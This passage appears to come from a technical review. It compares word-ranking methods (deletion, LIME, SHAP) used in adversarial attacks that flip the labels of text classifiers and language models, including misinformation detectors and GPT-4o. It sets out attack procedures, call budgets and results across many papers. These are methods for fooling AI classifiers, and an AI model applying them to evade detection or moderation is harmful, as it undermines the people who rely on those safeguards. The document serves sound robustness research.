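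IMDB is the only dataset where the LIME attack flipped more labels than BERT-ATTACK while changing fewer words, about six per review instead of nine. Human judges compared 50 altered reviews from each attack and found almost no difference in quality. BERT-ATTACK scored 0.82 for similarity of meaning and 0.88 for agreement with the original label, and the LIME attack scored 0.81 and 0.90. So cruder edits probably don't explain why the LIME attack did better on IMDB.

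### What else differed between the two attacks

Gao and colleagues write that "simply switching from masking to LIME" noticeably improves the attack. This would follow from their figures if the two attacks were otherwise identical, but the paper doesn't establish that they were.

The paper doesn't say whether its accuracy figures for BERT-ATTACK come from a rerun or were copied from the published results. The researchers must have had some of BERT-ATTACK's output, because they showed its altered texts to human judges and reported an extra similarity measure for it that they left blank for two older attacks. The accuracy figures could still be copies, in which case BERT-ATTACK and the paper's own attack may have been tested on separately trained classifiers.

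The replacement rules may also differ. Gao and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for relying on a synonym dictionary to limit replacements. For their own algorithm, they mention only a stop-word filter. Looser rules would help the LIME attack find replacements that flip the label, and could also explain the extra changes on Fake.

The call counts are also puzzling, because LIME's default of 5,000 samples exceeds the LIME attack's total on all four datasets. Gao and colleagues must have either used far fewer samples or left LIME's calls out of the count, but they don't give a sample size. If they left the calls out, the attack made far more than 1.3 to 1.9 times as many calls as BERT-ATTACK.

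Even by the reported counts, the LIME attack made 288 more calls than BERT-ATTACK, which made 454. Masking every word of an average IMDB review takes about 216 of those 454 calls. A tester could use the extra 288 to try replacements instead of computing a more elaborate ranking. PWWS tries replacements, and it beat the plain masking ranking in every case in the five-way comparison above.

Gao and colleagues also trained a second version of the attack with reinforcement learning. It learns which words to replace by earning rewards for flipping the label, preserving the meaning, and using few calls and edits. It reduced accuracy to 1.9% on IMDB and 2.6% on Fake, but only to 15.0% on AG News, well above BERT-ATTACK's 10.6%. This version changes too many things at once to show what LIME contributes, but the extra training didn't make up for the poor result on short news items.

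### A direct swap on short reviews

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, ran a more controlled test. Their main subject is attacks that see only labels, but in an appendix they take an attack with score access and replace its deletion ranking with LIME. They used MR, whose reviews average 18 words, and three classifiers: a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and BERT. The figures are in per cent:

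| Classifier | Accuracy after attack, deletion | Accuracy after attack, LIME | Words changed, deletion | Words changed, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| LSTM | 0.6 | 0.6 | 12.3 | 12.8 |
| BERT | 8.2 | 8.1 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

Zhu and colleagues label the accuracy columns "attack success rate", which must be a mistake. If 0.6% were a success rate, both attacks would fail on nearly every text they sent to the LSTM, and BERT would be the easiest of the three classifiers to fool. Elsewhere in the paper, TextFooler ranks words by deletion and flips 65.8% of the LSTM's labels on MR and 46.5% of BERT's, while changing at most a tenth of the words. The values make sense as accuracy after attack. BERT was 86.0% accurate on MR before the attacks, so both rankings flipped about 90% of its correct predictions.

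Deletion changed slightly fewer words on all three classifiers. For BERT the difference is about a fifth of a word per review, which hardly matters in practice. Zhu and colleagues conclude that LIME has no significant advantage when probabilities are available, because deletion already measures each word's influence well. They expect LIME to help more when the classifier returns only a label.

On the CNN and the LSTM, both attacks flipped almost every label, so the success rate couldn't show which ranking was better. The reviews are also much shorter than those in IMDB, so the result is consistent with LIME's poor performance on AG News but doesn't contradict its lead on IMDB. The results also don't report how many classifier calls the LIME ranking needed.

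Zhu and colleagues contrast their finding with XATA, an earlier attack by Chai and colleagues (2023) that also replaced deletion with a local explainer. XATA beat gradient-based and deletion-based attacks on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. It also worked on text regression, where a model predicts a number, such as how readable a passage is. But those comparisons were between whole attacks, so the swap on MR is a better test of the ranking, though it covers only one dataset.

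### BeamAttack on misinformation classifiers

BeamAttack targets classifiers that detect misinformation. Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter entered it in a competition and came second (*TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024*, 2024). The organisers let entrants see the classifiers' scores and query the classifiers as often as they liked, which suits a method such as LIME that needs many queries. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack in more detail.

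The attack ranks the words either with LIME or by masking each one and recording the change in the logit, the classifier's raw score for a class before it becomes a probability. It then runs a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at once. At each step it tries several replacements for a word in each text, and it may also delete the word or leave it alone. It keeps the versions that most lower the score of the original class. Once enough versions flip the label, it picks the one closest in meaning to the original text.

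Fazla and colleagues compared the two rankings in seven trials, keeping the search settings the same within each pair. They attacked BERT, a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions) and a version of RoBERTa trained to resist attacks. Their main measure is the BODEGA score, which multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1: whether the label flipped, how similar the new text is to the original in meaning, and how similar it is in spelling. In six of the seven trials, the attack flipped at least 99% of the labels with either ranking, so the score mostly reflects how little the attack had to change the text.

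| Task and classifier | BODEGA, masking | BODEGA, LIME | Calls, masking | Calls, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking, BiLSTM | 0.764 | 0.751 | 1,549 | 2,597 |
| News bias, BiLSTM | 0.903 | 0.891 | 666 | 1,529 |
| Rumours, BERT | 0.687 | 0.538 | 5,947 | 16,343 |
| Fact checking, BERT | 0.779 | 0.804 | 733 | 5,520 |
| Fact checking, RoBERTa | 0.8105 | 0.8110 | 112 | 557 |
| COVID-19, RoBERTa, wide beam | 0.585 | 0.486 | 5,505 | 9,714 |
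| COVID-19, RoBERTa, narrow beam | 0.532 | 0.550 | 973 | 1,858 |

LIME scored higher in three trials and lower in four. Its largest gain was 0.026, for BERT on fact checking, and its gain for RoBERTa on the same task was 0.0005. Its two largest losses were 0.149 and 0.099. LIME also needed 1.7 to 7.5 times as many calls.

These trials were small. Fazla and colleagues tuned their settings on subsets of 10 to 50 texts. They report the same COVID-19 result for masking with the wide beam in another experiment, which they say used ten texts. If the rumour trial also used ten texts, the gap between LIME's 70% success rate and masking's 90% is two texts.

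The trials may also have sometimes compared results from different texts. The masking result for the BiLSTM on fact checking matches the attack's final run on the full dataset, including the number of calls. If the LIME result came from a small tuning subset, the choice of texts could explain part of the difference between the two results.

Another way to judge the rankings is to count the calls the beam search makes after ranking, since a good order should let it finish sooner. Fazla and colleagues reduced LIME's samples from 5,000 to 500 to save calls, while masking takes about one call per word, and the news-bias articles average 314 words. Subtracting the ranking calls from each total leaves about 350 search calls for masking and about 1,030 for LIME, so LIME's order seems to have made the search almost three times as long.

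For BERT on fact checking, the total of 5,520 calls suggests that this trial still used 5,000 samples. If so, the search took about 520 calls with LIME and 685 with masking. LIME produced a better order in that trial, but its sampling used about 5,000 calls to shorten the search by about 165.

Fazla and colleagues conclude that BERT and RoBERTa are generally more vulnerable to the LIME ranking on fact checking and news bias. The seven trials support this for fact checking, though only barely for RoBERTa. The only news-bias trial uses the BiLSTM, and LIME did worse in it. They still chose LIME for BERT and RoBERTa on news bias in the final attack, presumably because they saw better results with it during tuning.

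Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues chose LIME for 3 of the 15 combinations of task and classifier. LIME scored higher slightly more often than that, but they preferred masking when its advantage was small. It's hard to tell exactly what the 2024 attack used, because they list one ranking method for each combination but their pseudocode adds the LIME and masking scores. The 2025 pseudocode uses one or the other.

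On news bias with BERT, the final attack used LIME and scored 0.84, against 0.60 for BERT-ATTACK. With the BiLSTM, it used masking and scored 0.90, against 0.64. The improvement is about the same size without LIME, so the high scores aren't evidence for LIME. Most of the improvement probably comes from the beam search and the wider choice of edits.

Small differences in BODEGA score are also weak evidence of whether a person would accept the altered text. Human judges examined a sample of BeamAttack's output, mostly from attacks on RoBERTa in the fact-checking task, and found that only 7% of the texts kept their original meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. In one case the attack changed a claim that a band "stopped being together" to "stopped being pants". The attack's average BODEGA score for that task and classifier was 0.82.

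### SHAP scores averaged over many texts

LIME ranks the words of each text separately. A 2023 attack instead used SHAP to make a single list of influential words and applied it to all texts. *Precise Language Deception* (Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues, 2025) explains how the list works and extends the attack to large language models.

The tester sets aside 100 texts from AG News and 40 from Wiki_PL, a set of Polish Wikipedia articles. The tester then uses SHAP to score the words in these texts and lists each word's average score. When attacking a new text, the tester looks up its words in this list and changes those with the highest scores.

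This saves many calls, because the tester runs SHAP only once and can then rank the words in each new text without calling the classifier again. But the list ignores context, giving a word the same score wherever it appears, and it can't rank words that weren't in the original group of texts. The 100 AG News texts average 38 words each, so they contain at most about 3,800 different words. Gniewkowski and colleagues expect scoring each text separately to work slightly better.

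Gniewkowski (2025), in *Rigorous Evaluation*, presents the attributions as a way to limit the attack's search to the most influential words. That is a reasonable use, but ranking words by the effect of deleting them serves the same purpose.

The 2023 attack beat TextFooler on three of five datasets and TextBugger, another attack, on four. Its reported improvement over TextFooler on Wiki_PL was more than 3,100%, but its best success rate on BERT there was only 10.89%. If the percentage compares success rates, TextFooler flipped about 0.3% of the labels, or roughly one of the 358 test articles.

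The type of edit also matters a great deal. Gniewkowski and colleagues report success rates for two kinds of edit that use the same kind of ranking. One replaces words with synonyms and the other deletes letters from them. The BERT figures come from the earlier study, and all figures are in per cent:

| Texts and edit | BERT | OpenChat | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, synonyms | 2.27 | 7.44 | 7.65 |
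| AG News, deleted letters | 2.99 | 7.85 | 7.69 |
| Wiki_PL, synonyms | 1.68 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Wiki_PL, deleted letters | 10.89 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

On Wiki_PL, deleting letters instead of using synonyms raised the success rate against BERT from 1.68% to 10.89%. TextFooler uses only synonyms, so much of its deficit may come from its edits rather than its ranking. Success rates are low overall partly because the altered text must score at least 0.95 for similarity to the original.

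The experiment shows that a tester can compute SHAP values for a language model behind an API. Gniewkowski and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to answer with a single digit for the class, and the API returned the log probabilities of the possible answers. They kept the instructions fixed, removed or changed words in the text, and turned the log probabilities into class probabilities. The method works only if the API returns log probabilities.

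OpenChat and GPT-4o-mini were easier to fool than BERT on AG News, but they had no training on the dataset and were less accurate to begin with, at 85% against 95% for the trained BERT classifier. On the Polish articles, all three were 99% accurate, and the two language models were much harder to fool than BERT. The table therefore doesn't show that language models are weaker in general.

SHAP also scores each word separately for each class, which helps when the tester wants a particular wrong answer. To push a text from class A to class B, Gniewkowski and colleagues subtract each word's score for B from its score for A and change the words with the largest difference. In a news item about funding for New York schools, "state" scored 0.021 for world news and −0.019 for business. Replacing it with "commonwealth" changed GPT-4o-mini's answer from world news to business. Deletion can produce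 the same kind of ranking, because each call returns the probabilities of all the classes.

None of these SHAP experiments compares SHAP with deletion-based or random word ranking while keeping the edits the same. The results show that the whole attack can fool a classifier, but not that SHAP ranks words better than a method that needs less computation.

### Do words acting together explain LIME's wins?

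Gao and colleagues suggest that LIME does better because it accounts for words that act together. This is plausible when a text is repetitive, as in the first section's example, where LIME assigned importance to "dull" and "boring" but deletion did not.

Words can also interact in the opposite way, when they affect the probability only if both are present. Suppose a classifier starts with a probability of 0.12 that a review is positive. It adds 0.40 if the review contains both "must" and "see", and 0.35 if it contains "funny". A review with all three words gets 0.87.

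| Word | Deletion | Shapley value | LIME, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "must" | 0.40 | 0.20 | about 0.23 |
| "see" | 0.40 | 0.20 | about 0.23 |
| "funny" | 0.35 | 0.35 | about 0.28 |

Deletion ranks "must" first. Neutralising it lowers the probability to 0.47, which flips the label with one edit. LIME and SHAP rank "funny" first because "must" has no effect in the versions of the text without "see". Neutralising "funny" lowers the probability only to 0.52, so the attack needs a second edit.

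Averaging over inputs with many words missing helps when words are interchangeable and can hurt when they depend on each other. LIME's linear model can't represent either pattern directly, so it spreads the joint effect across the words involved.

Gao and colleagues illustrate LIME with a spam comment that invites people to "visit my channel". In the altered versions they show, the spam probability is 0.99 when "channel" is present and 0.17 when it is missing, regardless of which other words are removed. Deletion would very likely rank "channel" first too, so the example doesn't show that considering words together helps.

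If redundancy explained LIME's wins, LIME should do better on long texts, which have more room for repetition. Gao and colleagues observe this pattern in their four datasets, but the BeamAttack trials don't show it. In those trials, LIME lost on news-bias articles (averaging 314 words) and rumour threads (146 words), and its largest win was on fact-checking texts (47 words). The trials used different classifiers and search methods from those of Gao and colleagues, but text length alone doesn't predict which ranking will win.

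LIME should also need fewer edits if it finds the words that jointly support a prediction. In seven comparisons, covering Gao and colleagues' four datasets and Zhu and colleagues' three classifiers, LIME changed a smaller share of words only on IMDB. Deletion's small but consistent advantage on MR is what we would expect from the "must see" example, though the experiment doesn't show that such phrases caused it.

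The LIME attack on BERT keeps a replacement only if it lowers the score of the correct class, so it would discard the first of two edits that work only together. It therefore isn't well suited to exploiting redundancy between words, though some of the benefit may remain because real classifiers rarely treat words as perfectly interchangeable.

Beam search suits LIME better because it can keep an edit that has little immediate effect and build on it later. LIME's advantage should therefore have had a good chance of appearing with BeamAttack, but LIME did better in only three of the seven trials.

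The small number of samples could be one reason. Fazla and colleagues found that 500 samples worked about as well as 5,000 on short texts but warned that longer texts might suffer. A 314-word article may have 150 or more distinct words, so LIME has to estimate at least that many coefficients from 500 samples, and the errors can change the word ranking. Long texts may contain the most redundancy, but they also need the most classifier calls before the ranking becomes reliable.

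## Ranking words when the classifier returns only a label

Deleting one word at a time did about as well as LIME when the classifier returned probabilities. If the classifier returns only a label, this method gives most words a score of zero, because removing any one of them leaves the label unchanged. LIME can still rank words because it removes many at once, and some of those larger changes flip the label.

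The main test of this idea is LimeAttack. Changing words in the order LIME ranked them flipped BERT's label 9.2 percentage points more often than changing them in random order on one set of film reviews, and 4.4 points more often on another. Those tests allowed 1,000 calls to the classifier per text, but Zhu and colleagues designed the attack for about 100. In a 2026 comparison at 1,000 calls, other label-only attacks beat LimeAttack in 16 of 20 tests. Most of the classifiers in this section date from 2019 or earlier, but the 2026 papers also test attacks on newer language models.

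### Why deletion stops working

When the classifier returns only a label, a word's deletion score is 1 if removing the word flips the label and 0 if it doesn't. Most texts contain several clues to their class, so removing one usually doesn't change the label.

The first section's three-word review shows the problem. Either "dull" or "boring" is enough to raise the probability of "negative" a lot, and "slow" raises it a little. Suppose that the tester can't see the probability, and the classifier reports "negative" when it is at least 0.70:

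| Words kept | Hidden probability | Negative? |
|---|---|---|
| "dull", "boring", "slow" | 0.95 | yes |
| "dull", "boring" | 0.90 | yes |
| "dull", "slow" | 0.95 | yes |
| "boring", "slow" | 0.95 | yes |
| "dull" | 0.90 | yes |
| "boring" | 0.90 | yes |
| "slow" | 0.55 | no |
| none | 0.50 | no |

None of the single deletions in the second, third and fourth rows flips the label, so all three words score 0 and the tester cannot rank them by score.

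A linear model fitted to all eight rows, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, gives "dull" a coefficient of 1 − 0.5 = 0.50, because all four rows with "dull" are negative and two of the four rows without it are. "Boring" also gets 0.50. "Slow" gets 0, because three of the four rows are negative whether it is present or not. The coefficients identify the two words that can change the label, but they do not show the small effect of "slow", because it never moves the probability across the threshold.

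Labels can give a better ranking than probabilities. In the earlier "must see" example, LIME and SHAP put "funny" first when given the probabilities, although neutralising either "must" or "see" would have flipped the label. With a threshold of 0.50, the review is positive only if it contains both "must" and "see". A linear fit to the labels therefore gives 0.50 to each of those words and 0 to "funny", which is the right order for an attack. Deletion also works on this review, because removing either "must" or "see" flips the label.

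The linear fit fails when the classifier gives an empty text the same label as the full text. If the three-word classifier started at 0.75 instead of 0.50, it would label all eight versions negative and every coefficient would be 0. A tester may therefore find it harder to rank the words of a text that belongs to the classifier's default class.

### How LimeAttack ranks and replaces words

Zhu and colleagues make as many altered copies of a text as it has words, replacing random words in each copy with a mask token. They classify the copies and record a 1 for each copy that keeps the correct label and a 0 for each one that doesn't. They then fit LIME's regression to these ones and zeros instead of probabilities, weighting each copy and penalizing complicated models, and rank the words by their coefficients.

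The attack then goes down the list, trying the 50 nearest synonyms for each word. If any of them flips the label, it keeps the altered text closest in meaning to the original. If none does, the attack can't determine without scores which replacement came closest to flipping the label. LimeAttack keeps about ten of the altered texts and moves on to the next word. A third of them are those most similar to the original, a third are the least similar, and the rest are random. An attack succeeds only if it changes fewer than 10% of the words.

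### Eighteen labels for nineteen coefficients

An MR review has 18 words on average, so the ranking step collects 18 labels and uses them to estimate 19 numbers, one for each word plus the intercept. LIME uses 5,000 samples by default, and even Interpreto, an explanation library that for-sight-ai documents, uses 100.

With fewer labels than coefficients, many rankings fit the data perfectly, and the penalty $\Omega$ determines which one results. Suppose the three samples for the three-word review are "dull boring", "slow" and a text with every word masked, and the classifier labels the first negative (1) and the other two not negative (0). The last two labels force the intercept and the coefficient of "slow" to be 0, but any coefficients for "dull" and "boring" that add up to 1 fit the first label. A small penalty on squared coefficients, as in LIME's public code, gives "dull" and "boring"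 0.50 each. A penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients gives one of them 1 and the other 0, but doesn't determine which word gets the 1.

Zhu and colleagues describe $\Omega$ as a count of nonzero coefficients, but the exact set-up is unclear. Their published paper filters out stop words before calculating importance, while an earlier version does so afterwards. If the regression leaves out stop words, a typical review has fewer coefficients than samples, and the penalty matters less.

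18 labels don't contain enough information to rank all 18 words. For a given set of masks, the labels can form only $2^{18}$ patterns, or about 260,000, while 18 words have about $6.4 \times 10^{15}$ possible orders. An attack may need only the first one or two words, though, and 18 labels could be enough to find those.

How easy it is to rank words from labels alone depends on the text. Suppose one word decides the label by itself, and each sample masks each word with probability one half. The label then changes exactly when that word is masked, and the chance that any particular other word fits the pattern equally well is 1 in 262,144. But in this case, deleting one word at a time would also find the word, with the same number of classifier calls, about one per word.

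LIME can help when two words can stand in for each other, but 18 samples are much less reliable in that case. The average label should differ by 0.50 between samples with and without one of the two words. With about nine samples in each group, an irrelevant word will often show a difference of 0.2 by chance, and the largest chance difference among the other sixteen words will usually be larger. One of those words can easily rank above "dull" or "boring".

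The formula for the weights also looks wrong as printed. Zhu and colleagues use

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 25$$

and define the distance $d_i$ as the cosine similarity between the altered text's mask and the original's. Similarity is highest when the texts are the same, so this gives the lowest weight to the copies that have changed least, which is the opposite of what LIME intends.

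The mistake would make almost no difference. Cosine similarity runs from 0 to 1 here, so with a width of 25 all the weights lie between 0.998 and 1. Using cosine distance instead would give the same range. The weights also have little effect on a fit that can match every label exactly. LIME's usual width is 0.25, which becomes 25 if the distances are multiplied by 100, so the formula may leave out a scaling step.

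### LIME order against random order

To test the ranking, Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a random order and left the rest of the attack unchanged. They attacked BERT with a budget of 1,000 calls, on MR and on SST-2, another set of sentences from film reviews:

| | MR, random | MR, LIME | SST-2, random | SST-2, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 30.1 | 39.3 | 32.1 | 36.5 |
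| Words changed (%) | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Average calls | 157 | 153 | 148 | 133 |

This is the best evidence that a LIME ranking helps when only labels are available. With that ranking, the attack flipped more labels, changed fewer words and made slightly fewer calls to the classifier. Zhu and colleagues describe the gains as 9 and 6 points, but their figures for SST-2 differ by only 4.4.

The limit on changed words is a likely reason that the order affects the success rate, since both attacks used far fewer calls than they were allowed. In an 18-word review, one changed word is 5.6% of the text and two are 11.1%, so the attack can change only one. A ranking that puts the right word first keeps the attack from building on a failed replacement and going over the limit with its next edit.

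The choice of which altered texts to keep matters almost as much as the order of the words. With the LIME order on MR, the success rate was 31.5% when keeping only the least similar texts, 32.1% when keeping random ones, 35.8% when keeping the most similar, and 39.3% with the mixture. The LIME order with only the least similar texts did barely better than random order with the mixture.

Zhu and colleagues didn't repeat the random-order test at 100 calls, the budget they consider realistic. Ranking the words in an average MR review takes 18 of those calls, which an attack that uses random order could use to try replacements. The gain from ranking at 1,000 calls therefore doesn't show that ranking helps at 100.

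### Small margins at 100 calls

The comparison at 100 calls is with four other label-only attacks: HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and TextHacker. All four replace random words until the label flips, then try to bring the altered text closer to the original, whereas LimeAttack starts from the original and moves away from it.

Each cell below shows LimeAttack's success rate followed by the best rate among the other four, both in per cent. Yahoo is a set of questions and answers sorted into ten topics.

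| Classifier | MR | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 49.9 / 49.4 | 42.8 / 40.0 | 20.9 / 20.5 | 43.7 / 41.8 |
| LSTM | 47.6 / 45.8 | 40.1 / 39.8 | 17.3 / 16.5 | 40.3 / 38.4 |
| BERT | 29.2 / 27.0 | 27.8 / 26.1 | 14.6 / 13.7 | 37.4 / 36.3 |

LimeAttack leads in all 12 cases, but by an average of only 1.4 points. On sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI, its lead is between 0.3 and 0.8 points. Zhu and colleagues ran each attack five times and tested the differences for statistical significance. In 5 of the 12 cases, LimeAttack's lead over the best rival is significant at the 5% level.

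These comparisons are between whole attacks, so the ranking may not explain the lead even where the lead is real. In one example, LimeAttack and LeapAttack both made a CNN misclassify a sentence by changing "inventive filmmaker" to "contrivance filmmaker". LimeAttack took 43 calls, while LeapAttack, which doesn't use LIME, took 30.

Ranking the words uses calls to the classifier even for texts that don't need a ranking. For a 36-word question from Yahoo, LimeAttack used 39 calls to flip an LSTM's label by changing "basketball" to "basketballs". With one sample per word, the ranking must have taken nearly all of those calls. HLBB, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack each needed six calls for the same text.

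This also makes the Yahoo results hard to interpret. The average Yahoo text has 151 words, so one sample per word would exceed the budget of 100 before the attack replaced anything. The successes must have come from shorter texts, or else the attack used fewer samples on long ones.

LimeAttack's altered texts were also a little less similar to the originals than those of HLBB, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, which search for similar texts directly. Human judges still gave 200 altered MR reviews 4.5 out of 5 for similarity in meaning. They assigned the right label to 76.7% of the altered reviews and 81.2% of the originals.

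### Swapping LIME for SHAP or a decision tree

Zhu and colleagues also tried two other ways to rank the words. One is SHAP. The other is a decision tree, which classifies the masked texts with a series of yes-or-no questions about which words are present. Unlike a linear model, a tree can represent "dull or boring" exactly, by asking about "dull" first and then, if it is missing, about "boring". The success rates, in per cent, were:

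| Ranking | CNN on MR, 100 calls | BERT on SST-2, 100 calls | CNN on MR, 2,000 calls | BERT on SST-2, 2,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 49.9 | 27.8 | 59.4 | 42.5 |
| SHAP | 49.7 | 27.7 | 61.2 | 44.3 |
| Decision tree | 50.1 | 27.9 | 61.6 | 44.1 |

At 100 calls, the three methods are within 0.4 points of one another. At 2,000 calls, LIME trails the other two by 1.6 to 2.2 points. Zhu and colleagues chose LIME because it needs less computation, and argue that the alternatives help only when there are many samples and calls.

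The three methods may nearly tie at 100 calls because they all find the same important words, or because the labels contain so little information that it makes no difference how the tester analyses them. Including random order in this table would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If random order also flipped about half of the CNN's labels at 100 calls, ranking the words would have helped very little.

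At 2,000 calls, SHAP and the tree beat LIME by a small margin on both classifiers. A tester who can make that many calls therefore has some reason to prefer them, at least when the classifier returns only labels.

### The cost of not seeing probabilities

When Zhu and colleagues removed the budget, LimeAttack flipped about as many labels as TextFooler, which ranks words by deletion and needs the probabilities. It used many more calls:

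| Classifier and texts | Success, TextFooler (%) | Success, LimeAttack (%) | Calls, TextFooler | Calls, LimeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MR | 60.9 | 62.5 | 52 | 269 |
| LSTM, MR | 65.8 | 61.2 | 50 | 253 |
| BERT, MR | 46.5 | 47.6 | 51 | 821 |
| CNN, SST-2 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 52 | 150 |
| LSTM, SST-2 | 52.1 | 50.5 | 51 | 320 |

For BERT on MR, LimeAttack needed 16 times as many calls as TextFooler to reach nearly the same success rate. On AG News, it beat TextFooler by 6.0 points on the CNN and 4.9 on the LSTM, with around 20 times as many calls. The AG News figures are less certain because PWWS has exactly the same four results for both classifiers in the table, which looks like a copying error.

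Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra calls to the ranking, but they describe it as using one sample per word, which takes about as many calls as deleting each word once. Unless they used more samples when calls were unlimited, the ranking accounts for about 18 of the 821 calls.

The search for replacements probably accounts for most of the rest. TextFooler can measure which synonym lowers the probability most, keep that one and move to the next word. LimeAttack has to carry about ten altered texts forward and try up to 50 synonyms in each, so a single word can take about 500 calls to the classifier. A better word ranking would reduce the number of words the attack has to try, but not the number of calls per word.

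### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Zhu and colleagues also attacked five larger models, which classified 100 MR reviews without training on the task. At 100 calls per review, the attack's success rate was 61% for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, 25% for gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, and between 28% and 52% for BART, DeBERTa and Flan-T5. These results are dated, as OpenAI has since replaced both of its models several times.

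Zhu and colleagues conclude that more accurate models resist the attack better, but their formula for the success rate may explain part of that pattern. As printed, it counts every text the model gets wrong after the attack, including those it already got wrong before. GPT-3 was 82% accurate on the original reviews and ChatGPT 92%. If Zhu and colleagues applied the formula as printed, 18 of GPT-3's 61 errors and 8 of ChatGPT's 25 could have been present before the attack.

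In a smaller test, Zhu and colleagues gave ChatGPT 20 texts from each of five attacks, all of which had already fooled BERT. Four of LimeAttack's texts fooled ChatGPT, as did four each from LeapAttack and TextHacker, although Zhu and colleagues describe LimeAttack's success rate as higher than that of the other methods.

### Learning which words matter during the attack

Deletion fails in the three-word example because the original text is too far from the threshold. Single changes are more informative if the tester starts from the other side of the threshold, neutralising all three words so that the review is no longer negative and then restoring each one on its own. Restoring "dull" or "boring" makes the review negative again, but restoring "slow" doesn't, so three calls identify the two important words. Restoration fails in the "must see" example, where deletion works, because no single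 word can make the review positive again.

Attacks that start from a heavily altered text can use this kind of information as they go. TextHacker keeps a table of word importance learned from its earlier edits. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for each position in the text, without an initial ranking.

The attack first replaces random words with random synonyms until the label flips, then restores some of the original words. From then on, it changes only the positions that are still altered. It picks one of these at random, proposes a new synonym, and sends the result to the classifier only if it is promising enough. If the classifier still mislabels the text, the attack again tries to restore original words. It also counts how often each position appears among the changes that flipped the label.

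A softmax turns these counts into importance scores, so a position with two more flips than another gets 7.4 times its score. The attack multiplies the importance by a measure of quality that combines similarity, the number of changed words, grammar and fluency. It is more likely to discard a candidate if this product is lower than the current text's. Unlike LIME, this ranking needs no extra calls, because the counts come from calls the attack makes anyway.

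Guo and colleagues tested what the importance counts add by removing them. On MR with BERT, using the counts raised the share of accepted candidates that flipped the label from 21.8% to 28.8% and lowered the share of changed words from 16.6% to 14.0%. They give the budget as 100 calls, but the results for the full attack match those they report elsewhere for 50.

In tests on MR and IMDB, Guo and colleagues' full attack changed fewer words than four other label-only attacks. On MR with 50 calls, all five flipped 90.7% of BERT's labels because they started from the same altered texts. The full attack changed 14.0% of the words, and the next best changed 21.6%. On IMDB with 400 calls, the figures were 4.2% and 14.1%.

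This comparison doesn't include LimeAttack, and LimeAttack's own results can't be compared directly with these. Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if it changed fewer than 10% of the words, and the average altered MR review here exceeds that limit. Many of the altered reviews in this comparison may also have lost their original meaning. In a test that allowed 100 calls for each MR review and 700 for each IMDB review, volunteers assigned the original label to 70.4% of the altered MR reviews and 90.6% of the altered IMDB reviews.

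Guo and colleagues also attacked three models from 2023 to 2025: LLaMA 2, Vicuna and a version of GPT-4o. On MR with 50 calls, the attack flipped 71.7% of GPT-4o's labels but changed about a fifth of the words. They tested the attack without the importance counts only on BERT, so it isn't clear how much the counts help against a large language model.

### LimeAttack in a 2026 comparison

Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, compared LimeAttack with six other label-only attacks. Their own method orders attacks rather than words, trying one after another on the same text until one succeeds. They chose the sequence by testing combinations on 100 MR reviews, and it doesn't include LimeAttack.

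For word ranking, the useful part is the comparison of the individual attacks. Each had 1,000 calls per text, could change at most 10% of the words, and had to score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original. The classifiers were a CNN, an LSTM, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and Qwen2.5, a language model from 2024. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 both with training on each task and without it, which they call zero-shot. In each cell, the first figure is LimeAttack's success rate and the second is the best rate among the other six attacks, in per cent:

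| Classifier | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 35.3 / 36.5 | 26.7 / 59.1 | 43.6 / 76.1 | 31.4 / 81.4 |
| LSTM | 28.6 / 29.6 | 26.4 / 42.2 | 34.8 / 62.2 | 29.1 / 81.4 |
| DistilBERT | 31.6 / 43.8 | 12.9 / 32.5 | 30.6 / 55.6 | 19.0 / 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on the task | 22.9 / 37.5 | 15.7 / 40.4 | 22.1 / 55.8 | 16.2 / 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 47.2 / 45.4 | 53.6 / 45.4 | 49.4 / 38.5 | 38.3 / 36.1 |

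LimeAttack did worse than the best rival in every test on the four trained classifiers. The gap was about one point for the CNN and the LSTM on SST-2, but between 45 and 55 points on Yelp, where reviews average 133 words. HQAAttack, which starts from an altered text and works back towards the original, was the best or joint best rival in most of these tests.

The number of calls the search takes probably explains much of the gap on long texts. With LimeAttack's original settings, ranking a Yelp review takes about 133 calls. The first word then takes up to 50 calls and each later word up to 500, so the budget runs out during the third word. This fits the results on the CNN, where LimeAttack's successful attacks changed 2.4% of the words, or about three per review, although the 10% limit would have allowed 13. An attack that starts with many changed words and then reduces their number can make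 much better use of that limit.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhu and colleagues, even for the attacks both papers tested. With an LSTM on AG News and 2,000 calls, Zhu and colleagues found success rates between 30.4% and 32.0% for LimeAttack and the four attacks they compared it with. With half as many calls, Chen and colleagues found 26.4% for LimeAttack, 36.2% for LeapAttack and 36.6% for TextHoaxer. The classifiers were trained separately and the similarity rules differ, which could favor some attacks over others. Chen and colleagues were promoting a combination of attacks, so they had less at stake in how these older attacks compared with one another.

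LimeAttack did much better on Qwen2.5 without training, where it beat the other six attacks on all four datasets. VIWHard came second each time. It also identifies important words first, but uses a separate model to do so instead of calling the target. Attacks that start from random replacements did far worse. TextHoaxer, for example, flipped 11.6% of the labels on SST-2 and 9.5% on Yelp.

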